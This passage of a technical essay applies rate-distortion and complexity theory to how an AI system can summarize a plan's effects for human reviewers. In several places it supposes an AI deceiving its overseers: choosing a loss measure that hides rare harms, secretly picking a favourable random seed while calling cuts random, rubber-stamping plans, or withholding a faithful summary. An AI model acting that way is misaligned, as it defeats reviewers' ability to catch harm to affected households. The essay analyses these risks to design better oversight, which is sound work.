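where Z is Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. W could stand for whether a plan leaves people better off, and X for a forecast score that centres on +1 if it does and −1 if it does not. Since the two possibilities are equally likely, the best guess is "better off" whenever X is positive. This guess is wrong when the noise pushes the score past zero from the correct side, which takes a deviation of more than one standard deviation in one direction. The probability of that is 15.9 per cent.

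Even a reviewer who has X to a thousand decimal places can do no better on this question than look at its sign. The sign takes one bit, so a longer summary of X cannot get the error below this figure.

The reviewer's loss therefore has two parts: the error that would remain with the full record, which statisticians call the Bayes risk, and the error added by the summary's brevity. If a reviewer who reads very short summaries misjudges 25 per cent of plans, about 16 points are Bayes risk and 9 come from brevity. A longer summary can remove only the 9 points, since reducing the Bayes risk would take a better forecast or more data.

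For squared error, the two parts add. Suppose the true benefit to each household typically differs from the best forecast by £60, and the summary reports the forecasts with a typical error of £10. The overall error is √(60² + 10²), or £60.83. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, one more bit per household halves the summary's own error to £5, and the overall error becomes £60.21. For a million households, a million extra bits would reduce the overall error by 62 pence per household.

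The average logarithmic loss also splits into two parts. The first is H(W|X), the uncertainty about W that remains even with the full record, and the second is the information about W that the summary drops. An overconfident world model understates the first part, and nothing in the record would reveal this.

### Summarizing first or judging first

There are two obvious ways to divide the work. In *compress-and-estimate*, the AI system shortens the record without regard to the question, and the reviewer judges from the shortened version. In *estimate-and-compress*, the AI system answers the question from the full record and sends the answer, compressed further if some errors are acceptable. Enttsel and Corlay relate the two methods to the theoretical limits as follows:

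R_W(D) ≤ R_X(D) ≤ the lower of the rates of the two methods.

R_W(D) is the rate that would be enough if the AI system could observe W directly, and R_X(D) is the indirect rate-distortion function. Bajić's limits are of the R_W(D) kind, so they are achievable if the record determines the answer but are generally too optimistic otherwise.

In the hidden-bit example, an error of 25 per cent would take 0.19 bits per plan if W were visible. Liu, Zhang and Poor solved the same example, and their formula gives about 0.37 bits for the best summary of the noisy score. Judging first and then compressing the verdicts takes about 0.43. (These averages assume that one message covers many plans.)

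Judging first wastes bits because a verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (Furutanpey and Bunte, 2026) gives an example with two cases, where the probability of "yes" is 60 per cent in the first and 90 per cent in the second. The best verdict is "yes" for both. Changing it to "no" raises the chance of error by 20 points in the first case and 80 in the second. An encoder that has to make some errors to save bits should make them in cases like the first, but it can't tell the two cases apart if it receives only the verdicts.

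The waste disappears if the summary must be as accurate as the full record allows, because there are then no added errors to distribute. Miguet, Dupraz and Mary (2026) prove in *Operational Indirect Rate-Distortion Functions for Classification Tasks* that the lowest rate achieving this accuracy is the entropy of the best verdict, if the best verdict is unique. Judging first is also optimal at every rate when W and X are jointly Gaussian and the loss is squared error.

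Enttsel and Corlay also propose a compromise that keeps the verdicts but compresses them with the modified distortion, calculated from how often each verdict turns out to be correct. They call it indirect estimate-and-compress, and it extends the chain:

R_W(D) ≤ R_X(D) ≤ indirect estimate-and-compress ≤ estimate-and-compress.

They tested these limits on three standard sets of images. On handwritten digits, where their classifier was 99.2 per cent accurate, both methods that judge first came close to R_W(D). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, the classifier was 74 per cent accurate and the indirect method always beat the plain one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds, the classifier was 76.1 per cent accurate and the improvement was substantial. Another method sends an answer drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities. On CIFAR-100 it beat the indirect method at error rates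 between 26 and 40 per cent, which confirms that compressing only the verdicts is not always best.

Existing systems use far more bits than any of these limits. Bajić puts the excess at a factor of at least 10 for classifying three-dimensional shapes, 100 for ImageNet and about 1,000 for finding objects in a scene, and attributes it to irrelevant information that the systems fail to remove. Enttsel and Corlay trace this failure to limited computing power at the sender. They derive their limits assuming that the sender runs a whole 45-megabyte classifier, but in the existing systems they examined, the sender runs only the first 28 or 12 megabytes and the receiver runs the rest. They also tried a crude code that merges the rarest verdicts into the most common one. It lost very little compared with the gap to existing systems, so better codes would not close that gap.

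In plan review, by contrast, the AI system has the computing power and the reviewer does not, which favours judging first. Summarizing first also has a drawback, which Miguet and colleagues found on CIFAR-100. They trained encoders to reproduce pictures and then trained a classifier on the compressed versions. As the number of bits grew, the reproductions kept improving, but the classifier's accuracy peaked at around 30 bits and then fell. They conclude that training for reproduction made the compressed versions harder for a standard classifier to learn from. An encoder trained on the classification task stayed fairly close to the ideal curve down to an error of about 25 per cent. The drop in accuracy suggests that a more faithful summary may not always be easier to judge from, although the experiment tested a classifier rather than a human reviewer.

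### What a bare verdict leaves out

If the AI system judges first, the shortest summary is "yes, people will be better off". This leaves the judgment to the planner, a drawback the formulas don't measure because they take as given the quantity W, the loss d and the probabilities that connect records with W. An AI system that sends verdicts supplies those probabilities itself, and if the reviewer has not defined "better off", it effectively chooses W too.

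The reviewer also can't tell from one verdict whether the AI system is being honest. If the system approved every plan, its verdicts would contain no information, but each would look the same as an honest one. A reviewer could compare many past verdicts with what happened, and the indirect method can describe a judge using only a table of such comparisons. But the reviewer learns the outcomes late, and never learns what would have happened under the rejected plans.

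Lack of space is a poor reason to give only a verdict. A page holds about 24,000 bits, and the verdict takes one. In the example with even odds, the exact number of outages adds about 11 bits, and the name of the worst-hit district adds at most 10. Sometimes the evidence and the conclusion can share the same bits. Liu, Zhang and Poor show that if W and X are single Gaussian quantities, a summary that must convey both within given squared errors needs no more bits than the more demanding of the two would need alone.

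A bare verdict also prevents reviewers from using what they know. Suppose the AI system considers "better off" and "worse off" equally likely before it looks at the record, and the reviewer has independent evidence that is three times as likely if people will be worse off. If the probability of "better off" given the record is 60 per cent, the reviewer's evidence lowers it to 33 per cent. If it is 90 per cent, the evidence lowers it to 75 per cent. The AI system's verdict is "yes" in both cases, but the reviewer should reject the first plan and might approve the second. The system can solve this problem by stating the probability to the nearest per cent, which takes less than seven bits. Tang and Yang (2025), in *Rate-Distortion Region for Distributed Indirect Source Coding with Decoder Side Information*, study readers who have such information of their own. In their model, the sender can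 also shorten the message by leaving out what the reader's information already supplies.

A reviewer may also want to check something other than the stated question. Furutanpey and Bunte argue that the number of bits a summary needs depends on the tasks it must support, not on whether a person or a machine reads it. A person making one narrow decision may need fewer bits than a machine with several tasks. In one experiment, they turned the internal data of an image classifier back into pictures. The classifier's remaining layers still gave their original answers, but in pictures from later layers, the chestnut wing patch that distinguishes a blue grosbeak from an indigo bunting became harder to see. At one late layer, programs trained to tell the two species apart were right 93.3 per cent of the time using the internal data and 82.5 per cent using the pictures. The test used only 30 photographs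 of each species, but it illustrates how a summary can preserve the answer to one question while losing evidence needed to answer a related one.

A summary can support checks of this kind only if they are included among the questions before the AI system writes it. *What Must Survive?* (2026) explains that when only a range of possible questions is known, the system must keep every distinction that could matter to any of them.

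## When the question is unknown, or the harm is rare

If the AI system knows a question in advance, it may need only a few bits to answer it. But reviewers often think of their questions while reading the summary. A reviewer reading about the grid plan might think of an elderly relative and want to know whether that relative's household will lose power. If the AI system can no longer add anything, the summary must already contain the answer for every household the reviewer might ask about.

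### Any one question out of a million

A message that can answer any one of many possible questions is a *random access code*. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, consider n independent entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a reader who must be able to answer a question about any entry correctly with probability p, where p is above one half. They prove that the message needs at least

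(1 − H(p)) n bits.

For a million households and answers that are right 90 per cent of the time, this is about 531,000 bits, the same as Shannon's rate for a 10 per cent error. The two match because the reader can reuse the message to answer all n questions and so reconstruct the record. As in the derivation of Shannon's rate, each answer leaves at most H(p) bits of uncertainty about its entry, so the message must supply at least 1 − H(p) bits per entry. A message that must answer one question not known in advance therefore needs as many bits as one that describes every household with the same accuracy.

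Small cases come fairly close to the limit. *Random Access Codes* (2026) shows that the best codes of certain sizes use the Hamming code, a set of strings chosen so that every possible record matches exactly one of them in every entry or all but one. For seven households there are 16 such strings, so a summary takes four bits, and the answers are right 87.5 per cent of the time on average. The lower limit for that accuracy is 3.2 bits.

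A random access code must be accurate about every household, whereas Shannon's theorem limits only the average error. A summary that reports 800,000 households exactly and leaves the reader to guess the other 200,000 is right 90 per cent of the time on average, but it is useless to anyone who asks about one of those 200,000. Ambainis and colleagues show that the stricter requirement adds at most about 7 log₂ n bits for n households, or 140 bits for a million, which is very little for a long record. The sender shuffles the entries and flips some of them at random before compressing, and the reader undoes both steps, so errors are equally likely to fall on any household.

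The stricter requirement matters more with only two households and a one-bit summary. The average accuracy can reach 75 per cent, but if the sender and the reader toss separate coins, no code guarantees better than 50 per cent for both households and all four possible records. If they share a coin, they can use it to choose which household the bit describes, and each household then gets a correct answer 75 per cent of the time.

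*Cryptography in a Quantum World* (2008) considers codes that give each entry i its own accuracy pᵢ. The same proof then gives a minimum length equal to the sum of 1 − H(pᵢ) bits over all entries. Suppose the reviewer wants 99.9 per cent accuracy for 10,000 vulnerable households and accepts 60 per cent for the others. The minimum is then about 39,000 bits, compared with 989,000 if every household needs 99.9 per cent. A reviewer who can say even roughly which households the questions will concern therefore needs a much shorter summary.

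### Asking the AI system directly

Live questioning takes about 21 bits instead of 531,000, because naming one household in a million takes about 20 bits and the answer takes one. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) calls this the index problem and uses it to show how much harder a task can become when messages travel in only one direction.

However, the reviewer must know what to ask. If one household in a thousand suffers serious harm and the reviewer asks about households at random, finding the first case takes an average of about 1,000 questions, or 21,000 bits. The reviewer can find a case much faster by asking whether anyone in the first half of the list suffers serious harm, then repeatedly halving the part that contains a case. This leads to a single household after about 20 answers. It works only if the reviewer can say what counts as serious harm and the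 AI system answers truthfully.

Some questions still take many bits to answer, even in conversation. Suppose the reviewer has a list of half the households, which the AI system has not seen, and wants to know whether any of them will lose power. *Communication Complexity* reports that, in the worst case, the number of bits the two must exchange grows in proportion to the number of households, however often they go back and forth and even if they accept a small chance of error. A short list avoids the problem, since naming 500 households with ventilators takes at most 10,000 bits.

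A reviewer may also want to hide the question, since an AI system that knows which household matters can tailor its answer. But if the question is completely hidden, the exchange again needs the full number of bits. *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes* covers the case of a reader who retrieves one entry from a single database without revealing anything about which one. After the exchange, the reader could have extracted any other entry equally well, so the messages form a random access code and need at least (1 − H(p))n bits. The result assumes secrecy that even unlimited computing power could not break.

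Questions about large groups need much less information, even if the reviewer chooses the group after reading the summary. Once the plan is final, the two parties can pick 24,000 households at random and record what happens to each on a single page. If the reviewer then asks about a group that includes half of all households, about 12,000 of the sampled households belong to it. The estimated share of that group with outages has a standard error of at most about half a percentage point. Halving that error takes four times as many bits, and *Communication Complexity* proves a lower bound for one-way messages that grows at the same rate. A random sample works well for unknown questions about groups, but it doesn't show what happens to most individual households.

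### Several reviewers

When several reviewers read one summary, each may have a different distortion measure. Let R₁(D₁) and R₂(D₂) be the lowest rates that satisfy two reviewers separately, and R(D₁, D₂) the lowest rate that satisfies both. Then

max(R₁(D₁), R₂(D₂)) ≤ R(D₁, D₂) ≤ R₁(D₁) + R₂(D₂).

The lower bound holds because a summary that satisfies both reviewers satisfies each one. The upper bound holds because the AI system can write two summaries and join them. Calculating R(D₁, D₂) means minimizing the information that the two reproductions together contain about the record, subject to both error limits. *Joint Rate Distortion Function of a Tuple of Correlated Multivariate Gaussian Sources* (2021) studies this minimization for correlated Gaussian quantities, each with its own error limit.

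Suppose the records are a million fair coin tosses, one for each household. Two reviewers who want the same total need 11 bits between them, the same as one reviewer. If one wants exact results for the first 500,000 households and the other for the rest, they need a million bits, the sum of what each needs alone. When their interests partly overlap, the rate is between the larger of their separate rates and the sum of the two. For example, if one wants the first 600,000 households and the other the last 600,000, each needs 600,000 bits alone, and together they need a million. A reviewer whose question is unknown is like a million reviewers who each want to know about a different household.

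### Summaries in layers

Reviewers may also differ in how much detail they want, or one reviewer may read a page and then ask for more. A layered summary starts with a coarse description and adds detail to it, but the best short summary may not be a good start for the best long one. Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, worked out when layering requires no extra bits, meaning that the first layer has rate R(D₁) and the layers together have rate R(D₂), where D₂ is the smaller error.

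Their condition is that the best coarse reproduction X̂₁ and the best detailed one X̂₂ can form a Markov chain with the record:

X → X̂₂ → X̂₁.

This means that somebody who has the detailed version learns nothing more about the record from the coarse version. In effect, the coarse version is the detailed one with noise added. For example, if a reproduction of the fair-coin record has 10 per cent of entries wrong, flipping just under 19 per cent of its entries at random gives a version with 25 per cent wrong and the statistics of the best code for that error. The AI system can therefore send 189,000 bits first and another 342,000 later, for the same total of 531,000 bits as a single summary.

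Equitz and Cover prove that Hamming distortion meets the condition if the entries are independent and have finitely many possible values. Gaussian quantities with squared error also meet it. They give a counterexample with three possible outcomes, 1, 2 and 3, where 2 is rare and the distortion is the distance between the true and reported outcomes. At one level of accuracy, the best code reports only 1s and 3s. At a coarser level it also reports 2s, which are off by at most 1. Adding noise to the 1s and 3s cannot produce a coarse version with the right statistics, so a reviewer who reads in stages needs a longer summary in total.

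The result also requires long records. For a single Gaussian quantity, the best two-bit summary extends the best one-bit summary, but the best three-bit summary does not extend the best two-bit one. *Successive Refinement for Lossy Compression of Individual Sequences* (2025) studies layering for particular records, without assuming a random source.

The layers can also answer different questions. *Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources* (2017) allows a separate distortion measure at each stage. The first layer could give the total number of outages and the second the exact record. This requires no extra bits, because the exact record determines the total. But *Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (2015) notes that for some sources and distortion measures, two readers cannot both get their lowest rates at once.

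Layering works best if the writer plans for it. Cohen, Draper and colleagues (2006), in *Stealing Bits From a Quantized Source*, study how well someone can shorten a finished description that wasn't designed to be shortened. The best trade-off they can guarantee between length and accuracy generally differs from the rate-distortion curve. An assistant who shortens an AI system's long summary may therefore lose more than the system would have lost by writing a short one.

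### A thousand harms among a million households

Now suppose each household has an independent 0.001 probability of serious harm, so the plan seriously harms about 1,000 households. The number of bits depends heavily on which errors the reviewer allows.

| What the reviewer requires | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| At most 0.1% of entries wrong on average | 0 |
| No missed harms, and false alarms for at most 1% of unharmed households | about 6,600 |
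| The same, with a standard Bloom filter | about 9,600 |
| An exact list of the harmed households | about 11,400 |

The empty summary passes because a guess of "no harm" is wrong for only 0.1 per cent of households, but it misses every harm.

For the exact list, the entropy per household is

H(0.001) = 0.001 log₂ 1,000 + 0.999 log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.00997 + 0.00144 = 0.0114 bits,

or about 11,400 bits for a million households. That is less than half a page in an efficient code. As ordinary text, a list of 1,000 six-digit household numbers would fill more than two pages.

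The remaining requirement is that the summary must flag every harmed household, though it may also flag unharmed ones. *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023) describes this as one-sided error. The lower limit follows from an argument in *Static Retrieval Revisited* (2025).

1. The reviewer uses the summary to check every household. It flags all 1,000 harmed households and 1 per cent of the other 999,000, which makes about 10,990.
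2. The AI system then says which 1,000 of the flagged households are the harmed ones. There are about 2^4,800 possibilities, so this takes about 4,800 bits.
3. The two messages together give the exact list, which takes about 11,400 bits. The summary must therefore supply at least the other 6,600.

A random list, like the one in Shannon's proof, shows that this is also about enough. The two parties draw a long list of random sets of households in advance, each containing any given household with probability 1 per cent. A set contains all 1,000 harmed households with probability (1/100)^1,000, or about 2^(−6,640). The AI system therefore has to search about 2^6,640 sets to find one that does, and sending that set's position in the list takes about 6,640 bits. *Adaptive Quotient Filters* (2024) states the general limit as log₂(1/ε) bits per listed item, plus or minus a constant, where ε is the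 false-alarm rate.

No computer could search such a list, but the *Bloom filter*, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970, is a practical alternative. It is a row of cells that start at 0. A fixed rule assigns several cells to each household, and the AI system sets the cells of every harmed household to 1. If a reviewer looks up a household and finds a 0 in any of its cells, the household is certainly unharmed. *Cuckoo Filter* (2016) gives the filter's size as about 1.44 log₂(1/ε) bits per item, where ε is the false-alarm rate. A rate of 1 per cent requires about 9,600 cells in total, with seven assigned to each household.

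The filter saves 4,800 bits but makes more work for the reviewer. About ten out of every eleven flagged households are false alarms, so the reviewer has to look into nearly 11,000 cases to find 1,000. If the exact list fits on the page, it is the better choice here. The saving grows as harms become rarer, because an exact list needs more bits per harm when there are more households to distinguish, while a filter with a fixed false-alarm rate does not.

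### Average loss and worst-case loss

The empty summary is an extreme case of a general rule. Equitz and Cover give the best code for Hamming distortion when each entry has several possible values, and this code never reports a value whose probability is below a threshold. Suppose a household has no outage with probability 90 per cent, a short outage with probability 9.9 per cent and a dangerous one with probability 0.1 per cent. By their formula, once the permitted error reaches 0.2 per cent, the best summary never reports a dangerous outage. Between 0.2 and 10 per cent, it uses all its bits on short outages. The threshold depends only on probability, so the severity of an outcome makes no difference.

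One response is to limit the error on the worst record instead of the average error over all possible records. *Erasure Multiple Descriptions* (2010) compares these two criteria. Limiting the error on the worst record does little for rare harms, because the limit still depends on how many entries are wrong. If the reviewer permits errors in up to 0.11 per cent of entries, the empty summary meets the limit for all but about one in a thousand of the records this source produces. *An Information-Spectrum Approach to Multiterminal Rate-Distortion Theory* shows that, for independent entries and under mild conditions on the distortion measure, limiting the error on nearly every record requires no higher rate than limiting the average error.

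The other meaning concerns the worst entry within a record. A rule against missed harms is an example, because it assigns infinite distortion to a single missed harm, and no number of correct entries can offset that. For numerical effects, *Hypergraph-based Source Codes for Function Computation Under Maximal Distortion* (2022) applies a tolerance to each value. A reviewer could require every household's predicted bill to be within £10 of the right figure, instead of accepting a typical error of £10 that hides a few enormous ones.

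Other measures fall in between. *A Rate-Distortion Approach to Caching* (2016) uses *f-separable* distortion, which applies an increasing function f to each entry's error, averages the results and converts the average back with the inverse of f. Suppose one summary of 100 bills misstates each by £10, and another summary of the same bills misstates only one, by £1,000. The average error is £10 in both. If f squares the errors, the first summary still scores £10 but the second scores £100. A steeper f gives large errors even more weight.

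### Harms that arise only in combination

All these measures score entries one at a time, so they can miss harms that arise only from a combination of entries. Suppose a plan takes a hospital's main power line out of service for a night and also delays the fuel delivery for its generator. Either change alone is harmless, but together they could leave the hospital without power. A measure that adds up separate errors assigns a small error to omitting each change, and only the sum of those two errors to omitting both.

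If the world model simulates all the changes together and the record has an entry for the hospital's power supply, the blackout appears there as a single rare harm, and a summary with no missed harms would include it. Otherwise, the reviewer must work out the danger from its parts and needs every part to be right. If each entry independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a reviewer who needs 20 entries gets all of them right only 12 per cent of the time. *A Hypercontractive Inequality for Matrix-Valued Functions with Applications to Quantum Computing* (2007) proves a limit for summaries that must support questions about any k entries together. When the summary is very short compared with the record, the chance of getting all k right is close to 2^(−k), the same as guessing, or about one in a million for 20 entries.

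An argument on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, takes this problem further. On 15 March 2011, a user called bentarm started a thread, *The Friendly AI Game*, in which people proposed goals for an AI system and others explained how each could go wrong. A user called Alexandros suggested that the system should do nothing its designer would not approve of, and should submit every plan to an emulation of the designer. The argument comes from a reply whose author has since deleted their account.

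1. The AI system's plan consists of "ten thousand tiny changes". Each is harmless alone, but certain of them together cause a catastrophe.
2. A person cannot take in all the predicted consequences, so the system must reduce them to the essentials.
3. To do that, it must understand which details are morally salient.
4. A system that understands this "is one that doesn't need the oversight".

Alexandros had no valid response at the time. Another user, ArisKatsaris, disputed the argument with two examples. A mechanic knows that a customer will care about a $200 repair bill, but not whether the customer would rather have the money or a working car. A waitress mentions that the ice cream contains peanuts and asks if that is all right, because she does not know whether the customer is allergic or indifferent to peanuts. In both cases, someone can pick out a detail worth mentioning without being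 able to make the decision for the customer.

These examples considerably weaken the final step. Another problem is that understanding what matters to people is different from caring about it. A fraudster knows which details the victim would want to hear. An AI system that can write a perfect summary could still need oversight, because it might choose not to write one.

The waitress's approach is a form of one-sided error, which accepts false alarms to avoid missing anything. It works well for single details but less well for combinations. Ten thousand changes form about 50 million pairs, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag about 500,000 pairs, and larger combinations are far more numerous. The difficulty is finding the dangerous combination, and the anonymous argument is right that the reviewer depends on the AI system for that. Once the system has found it, reporting it takes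 no more than 10,000 bits, one to mark each change as in or out.

### Who chooses the distortion measure

Rate-distortion theory takes the distortion measure as given. If the AI system chooses the measure, its promise to keep distortion low means little. With a plain average, for example, the system could leave out all 1,000 serious harms and still meet a limit of 0.1 per cent. A reviewer can prevent this by fixing the measure before seeing the plan, and either allowing no missed harms or giving vulnerable households more weight.

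But a reviewer can give weight only to effects they have thought of. For harms nobody listed, they have to rely on the AI system's judgment, ask questions until something turns up, or request a summary detailed enough to answer almost any question. To combine these approaches, the reviewer could list the harms the summary must never miss, and the system could add anything else it thinks the reviewer might object to. A random sample of households, chosen after the plan is final, would then give some chance of noticing a widespread effect that neither had listed.

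Another option is to let the people affected choose their own questions. Each household could ask the AI system how the plan would affect that household, in an exchange of about 21 bits, and object if the answer was bad. No one would have to read a million entries, and people on ventilators would not depend on a reviewer to remember them. But every household could find its own entry acceptable and still miss a harm that arises from the combination of entries.

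## What changes when the reader has limited time

Rate-distortion theory measures the number of bits in a summary but not the time its reader spends decoding them. Logical depth measures time, but only for exact reconstruction from a nearly shortest description that is already available. A reviewer with a deadline can tolerate some errors and may not have such a description.

### Finding, unpacking and checking

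Somebody has to find a short description of the record, the reader has to unpack it, and anyone who distrusts it has to check it. One of these tasks can be easy while another is hopeless. A description can be quick to unpack but very hard to find, because a computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product. A description can also be easy to find but hopeless to unpack. Anyone who has a list of which of a million programs halt can describe it briefly by counting the ones that do, but recovering the list from that count is hopeless.

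A reader who has the record can check the summary against it in about the time it takes to unpack the summary. A reader who has only the summary has to check it against what the plan does in the world model, and the obvious way to do that is to run the simulation again.

In plan review, the AI system normally does the finding, and neither it nor the reviewer may notice if it misses a shorter description.

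### A time limit on the rate-distortion curve

The individual rate-distortion function can include a time limit t in the same way as Kolmogorov complexity:

r_x(δ, t) = min { |p| : U(p) halts within t steps and d(x, U(p)) ≤ δ }.

The time-bounded version of r_x(δ) is the length of the shortest program that prints an acceptable approximation of x within t steps. If no error is allowed, it equals the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity K^t(x), and as t grows it falls to r_x(δ). Applying it to a reviewer assumes that the person can be modelled as a computer limited to t steps, but its other properties follow from the definition.

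More time or more permitted error never lengthens the shortest program, because every program that qualified before still qualifies. Under Hamming distortion, changing the permitted error has a limited effect. Suppose a program prints an approximation with 2 per cent of a million entries wrong. Adding a list of 10,000 entries to flip reduces the error to 1 per cent, and an efficient code for the list takes at most about 81,000 bits. Lowering the permitted error from 2 to 1 per cent therefore lengthens the shortest program by at most about that much, provided there is time to apply the corrections. The saving from extra time has no such limit, and for the string that Bennett constructed it is about half the string's length.

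The depth bound carries over if every acceptable approximation is deep.

1. Suppose that every x̂ within distortion δ of x has a depth above t at significance level b.
2. By the bound for exact descriptions, any program that prints such an x̂ within t steps has more than K(x̂) + b − c bits.
3. Since K(x̂) is at least r_x(δ), it follows that r_x(δ, t) > r_x(δ) + b − c.

The first condition is demanding, because a single shallow approximation is enough to violate it. Suppose that 1 per cent of the million programs in the halting list halt, but only after more than a thousand steps. A short program can run each one for a thousand steps, which takes about a second in total, and list any still running as never halting. The resulting list is shallow and 99 per cent correct, although the exact list is extremely deep. Its only errors are the programs that halt late, so a plan summary made in the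 same way would miss the harms that take longest to develop.

Coin tosses are shallow, so a time limit adds little to the length of their description. The table shows how many bits each of three methods needs to describe any record of a million entries while getting at most one entry in seven wrong.

| Method | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Quote five sevenths of the entries and fill in the rest with their commoner value | 714,000 |
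| Use the Hamming code on groups of seven entries | 571,000 |
| Use the best code, with unlimited time | about 408,000 |

Both of the first two methods decode almost instantly, and fast codes for larger groups can come closer to the last figure.

Unlike K, r_x(δ, t) is computable for a fixed t. A computer could in principle run every program of up to about n bits for t steps and compare the outputs with x. But there are about 2^n programs to try, so finding the best summary can be impractical even if reading it would take only a second.

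### A million effects from a 256-bit seed

Suppose the grid plan includes a lottery for power cuts on the coldest night, in which each household has an even chance of losing power. A program draws the lottery by stretching a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. Cryptographers call such a program a *pseudorandom generator* if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage.

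Whoever holds the seed can describe the record with just the seed and the generator, perhaps a few thousand bits in all, and can reproduce the record from them in well under a second. Someone without the seed could try every possible seed, but at a billion a second this would take more than 10^60 years. If the generator is sound, no feasible method will find the seed.

The record is hard to compress but not deep, because a nearly incompressible program prints it quickly. Depth does not measure how hard it is to find that program.

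A description of the lottery could therefore mislead. The statement "The cuts fall at random" would pass any feasible statistical test, yet the AI system would have the exact list of households that lose power. The system could also have tried many seeds and kept a convenient one. About 1,000 tries are enough to find a seed that spares ten chosen households. A reviewer who is given the seed can confirm the list of cuts but can't tell how the system picked the seed. Drawing the seed in public after the plan is final would prevent the system from choosing it.

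### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) of the lottery record is small, because it counts the shortest fast program whether or not anyone can find it. It therefore does not express the position of a reader without the seed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define two quantities that do. Their observer has a computing budget T and describes data X from a random source with a model P. The model is a program that can calculate the probability of any outcome, and generate random outcomes, within T steps. The best model P* minimizes

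|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)),

which is the length of the model plus the average number of bits it takes to specify the data for someone who has the model. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* S_T(X), the structure that the observer can extract. The second term, calculated for P*, is the *time-bounded entropy* H_T(X), the part that remains unpredictable.

For example, suppose that three models compete to describe a million-entry record, with these invented figures:

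| Computing budget | What the best model does | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | treats every entry as a coin toss | 100 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Medium | recognizes common patterns | 50,000 bits | 700,000 bits |
| Large | simulates the process | 5,000 bits | 600,000 bits |

A larger budget never increases the total, but epiplexity can rise and then fall, as it does here.

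For a generator that stretches k random bits into n bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that every observer with a polynomial budget faces

n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where ε is the largest advantage that any feasible test has and c is a constant. The output looks like almost pure noise, although its Shannon entropy is only k bits. The proof turns a successful model into a test.

1. For each whole number j from 1 to n, test whether the model P describes a string in at most n − j bits.
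2. P's probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−j) strings pass. A string of coin tosses therefore passes with a probability of at most 2^(−j).
3. The generator's output passes with a probability of at most 2^(−j) + ε, since otherwise the test would distinguish it from coin tosses.
4. Adding these probabilities for all j shows that P saves at most 1 + nε bits on average.

If no feasible test had an advantage above one in a million, an observer of the lottery could save only about two bits out of a million.

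The theorem depends on the existence of pseudorandom generators, which nobody has proved. It also describes what happens as seeds get longer, so applying it to one generator with a 256-bit seed requires another assumption about that generator. The million bits are a property of the source, a lottery with an unknown random seed. Once the seed is fixed, only one record is possible, and a fast model could contain the seed. Time-bounded entropy therefore measures what an observer cannot predict before learning the outcome, not anything in the finished list of cuts.

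A version for single records would need a different definition. Sophistication counts the bits of structure in an exact description, and Finzi and colleagues show that adding a time limit makes it useless. The structural part could always be the same short program, which runs the other part as code and stops when time is up. The other part would then contain everything specific to the record, so every string would count as having almost no structure.

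A reader's background knowledge can change epiplexity drastically. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a financial-crisis simulator. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulator's output, but the epiplexity of that output can fall sharply if the risk model also receives the simulator's code. For a reviewer who has the world model, the same drop occurs only if the reviewer has enough time to run it.

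The order of the information also matters, although it makes almost no difference to Shannon entropy or Kolmogorov complexity. Working out the final position of a chess game from its moves takes only simple bookkeeping, while working back from the position to the moves takes inference. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on both orders. The harder order, with the position first, had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, and models trained on it later judged unfamiliar positions more accurately. The easiest summary to read may therefore not always be the most instructive.

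### Measuring structure in cellular automata

Nobody can search all programs for the best model, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how the networks' prediction errors fall. The simplest estimate is the area between the training curve and its final level. This area is small both for trivial data, where the error drops at once, and for noise, where it never drops. A more rigorous method takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives estimates several times lower, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

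Finzi and colleagues tested three cellular automata. Each example began with a random row of 64 cells, and the network had to predict the row after 48 steps. The data for each automaton came to 100 million tokens, the symbols that a language model processes.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | seemingly random | high | low |
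| 54 | moving patterns that collide | medium | high |

All three rules are equally short and take the same number of steps to run, so neither program length nor the amount of simulation explains the differences.

The result for rule 30 depends heavily on the type of observer. Running the rule for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, which an ordinary computer finishes in microseconds with a program of a few lines. The formal definition considers every program within the compute budget, so both quantities should be close to zero for any observer whose budget covers those updates. The measured values apply to networks that must produce the last row without writing out the rows in between. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed network design among their sources of error and expect such errors to be minor in most cases, but for rule 30 the design seems to account for the whole result.

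The paper's follow-up experiment on rule 54 compared a network that predicts the last row directly with one that can work through the intermediate rows. At low budgets, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more patterns and their collisions. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly became the better model, and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned the simple rule. A reader who cannot run a simulation may therefore need a longer explanation than one who can. For the grid, a guide to typical failure patterns could be longer than the simulator's rules and still be more useful.

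Epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to the reader. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks on five kinds of text and tested them on seven other tasks. Higher epiplexity went with better average results (correlation 0.88, p = 0.05), but five data points are weak evidence. Selecting training data by epiplexity raised accuracy only slightly over the best earlier method, from 42.8 to 43.3 per cent for larger networks and from 39.4 to 39.5 per cent for smaller ones.

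*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) studies a fast approximation to epiplexity. It proves that two representations of the same data can have identical scores even though one allows perfect classification and the other allows classification no better than chance. By the same logic, a reviewer could learn a great deal about how the grid behaves from a summary that leaves out everything about people on ventilators.

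### Coarse questions about irreducible processes

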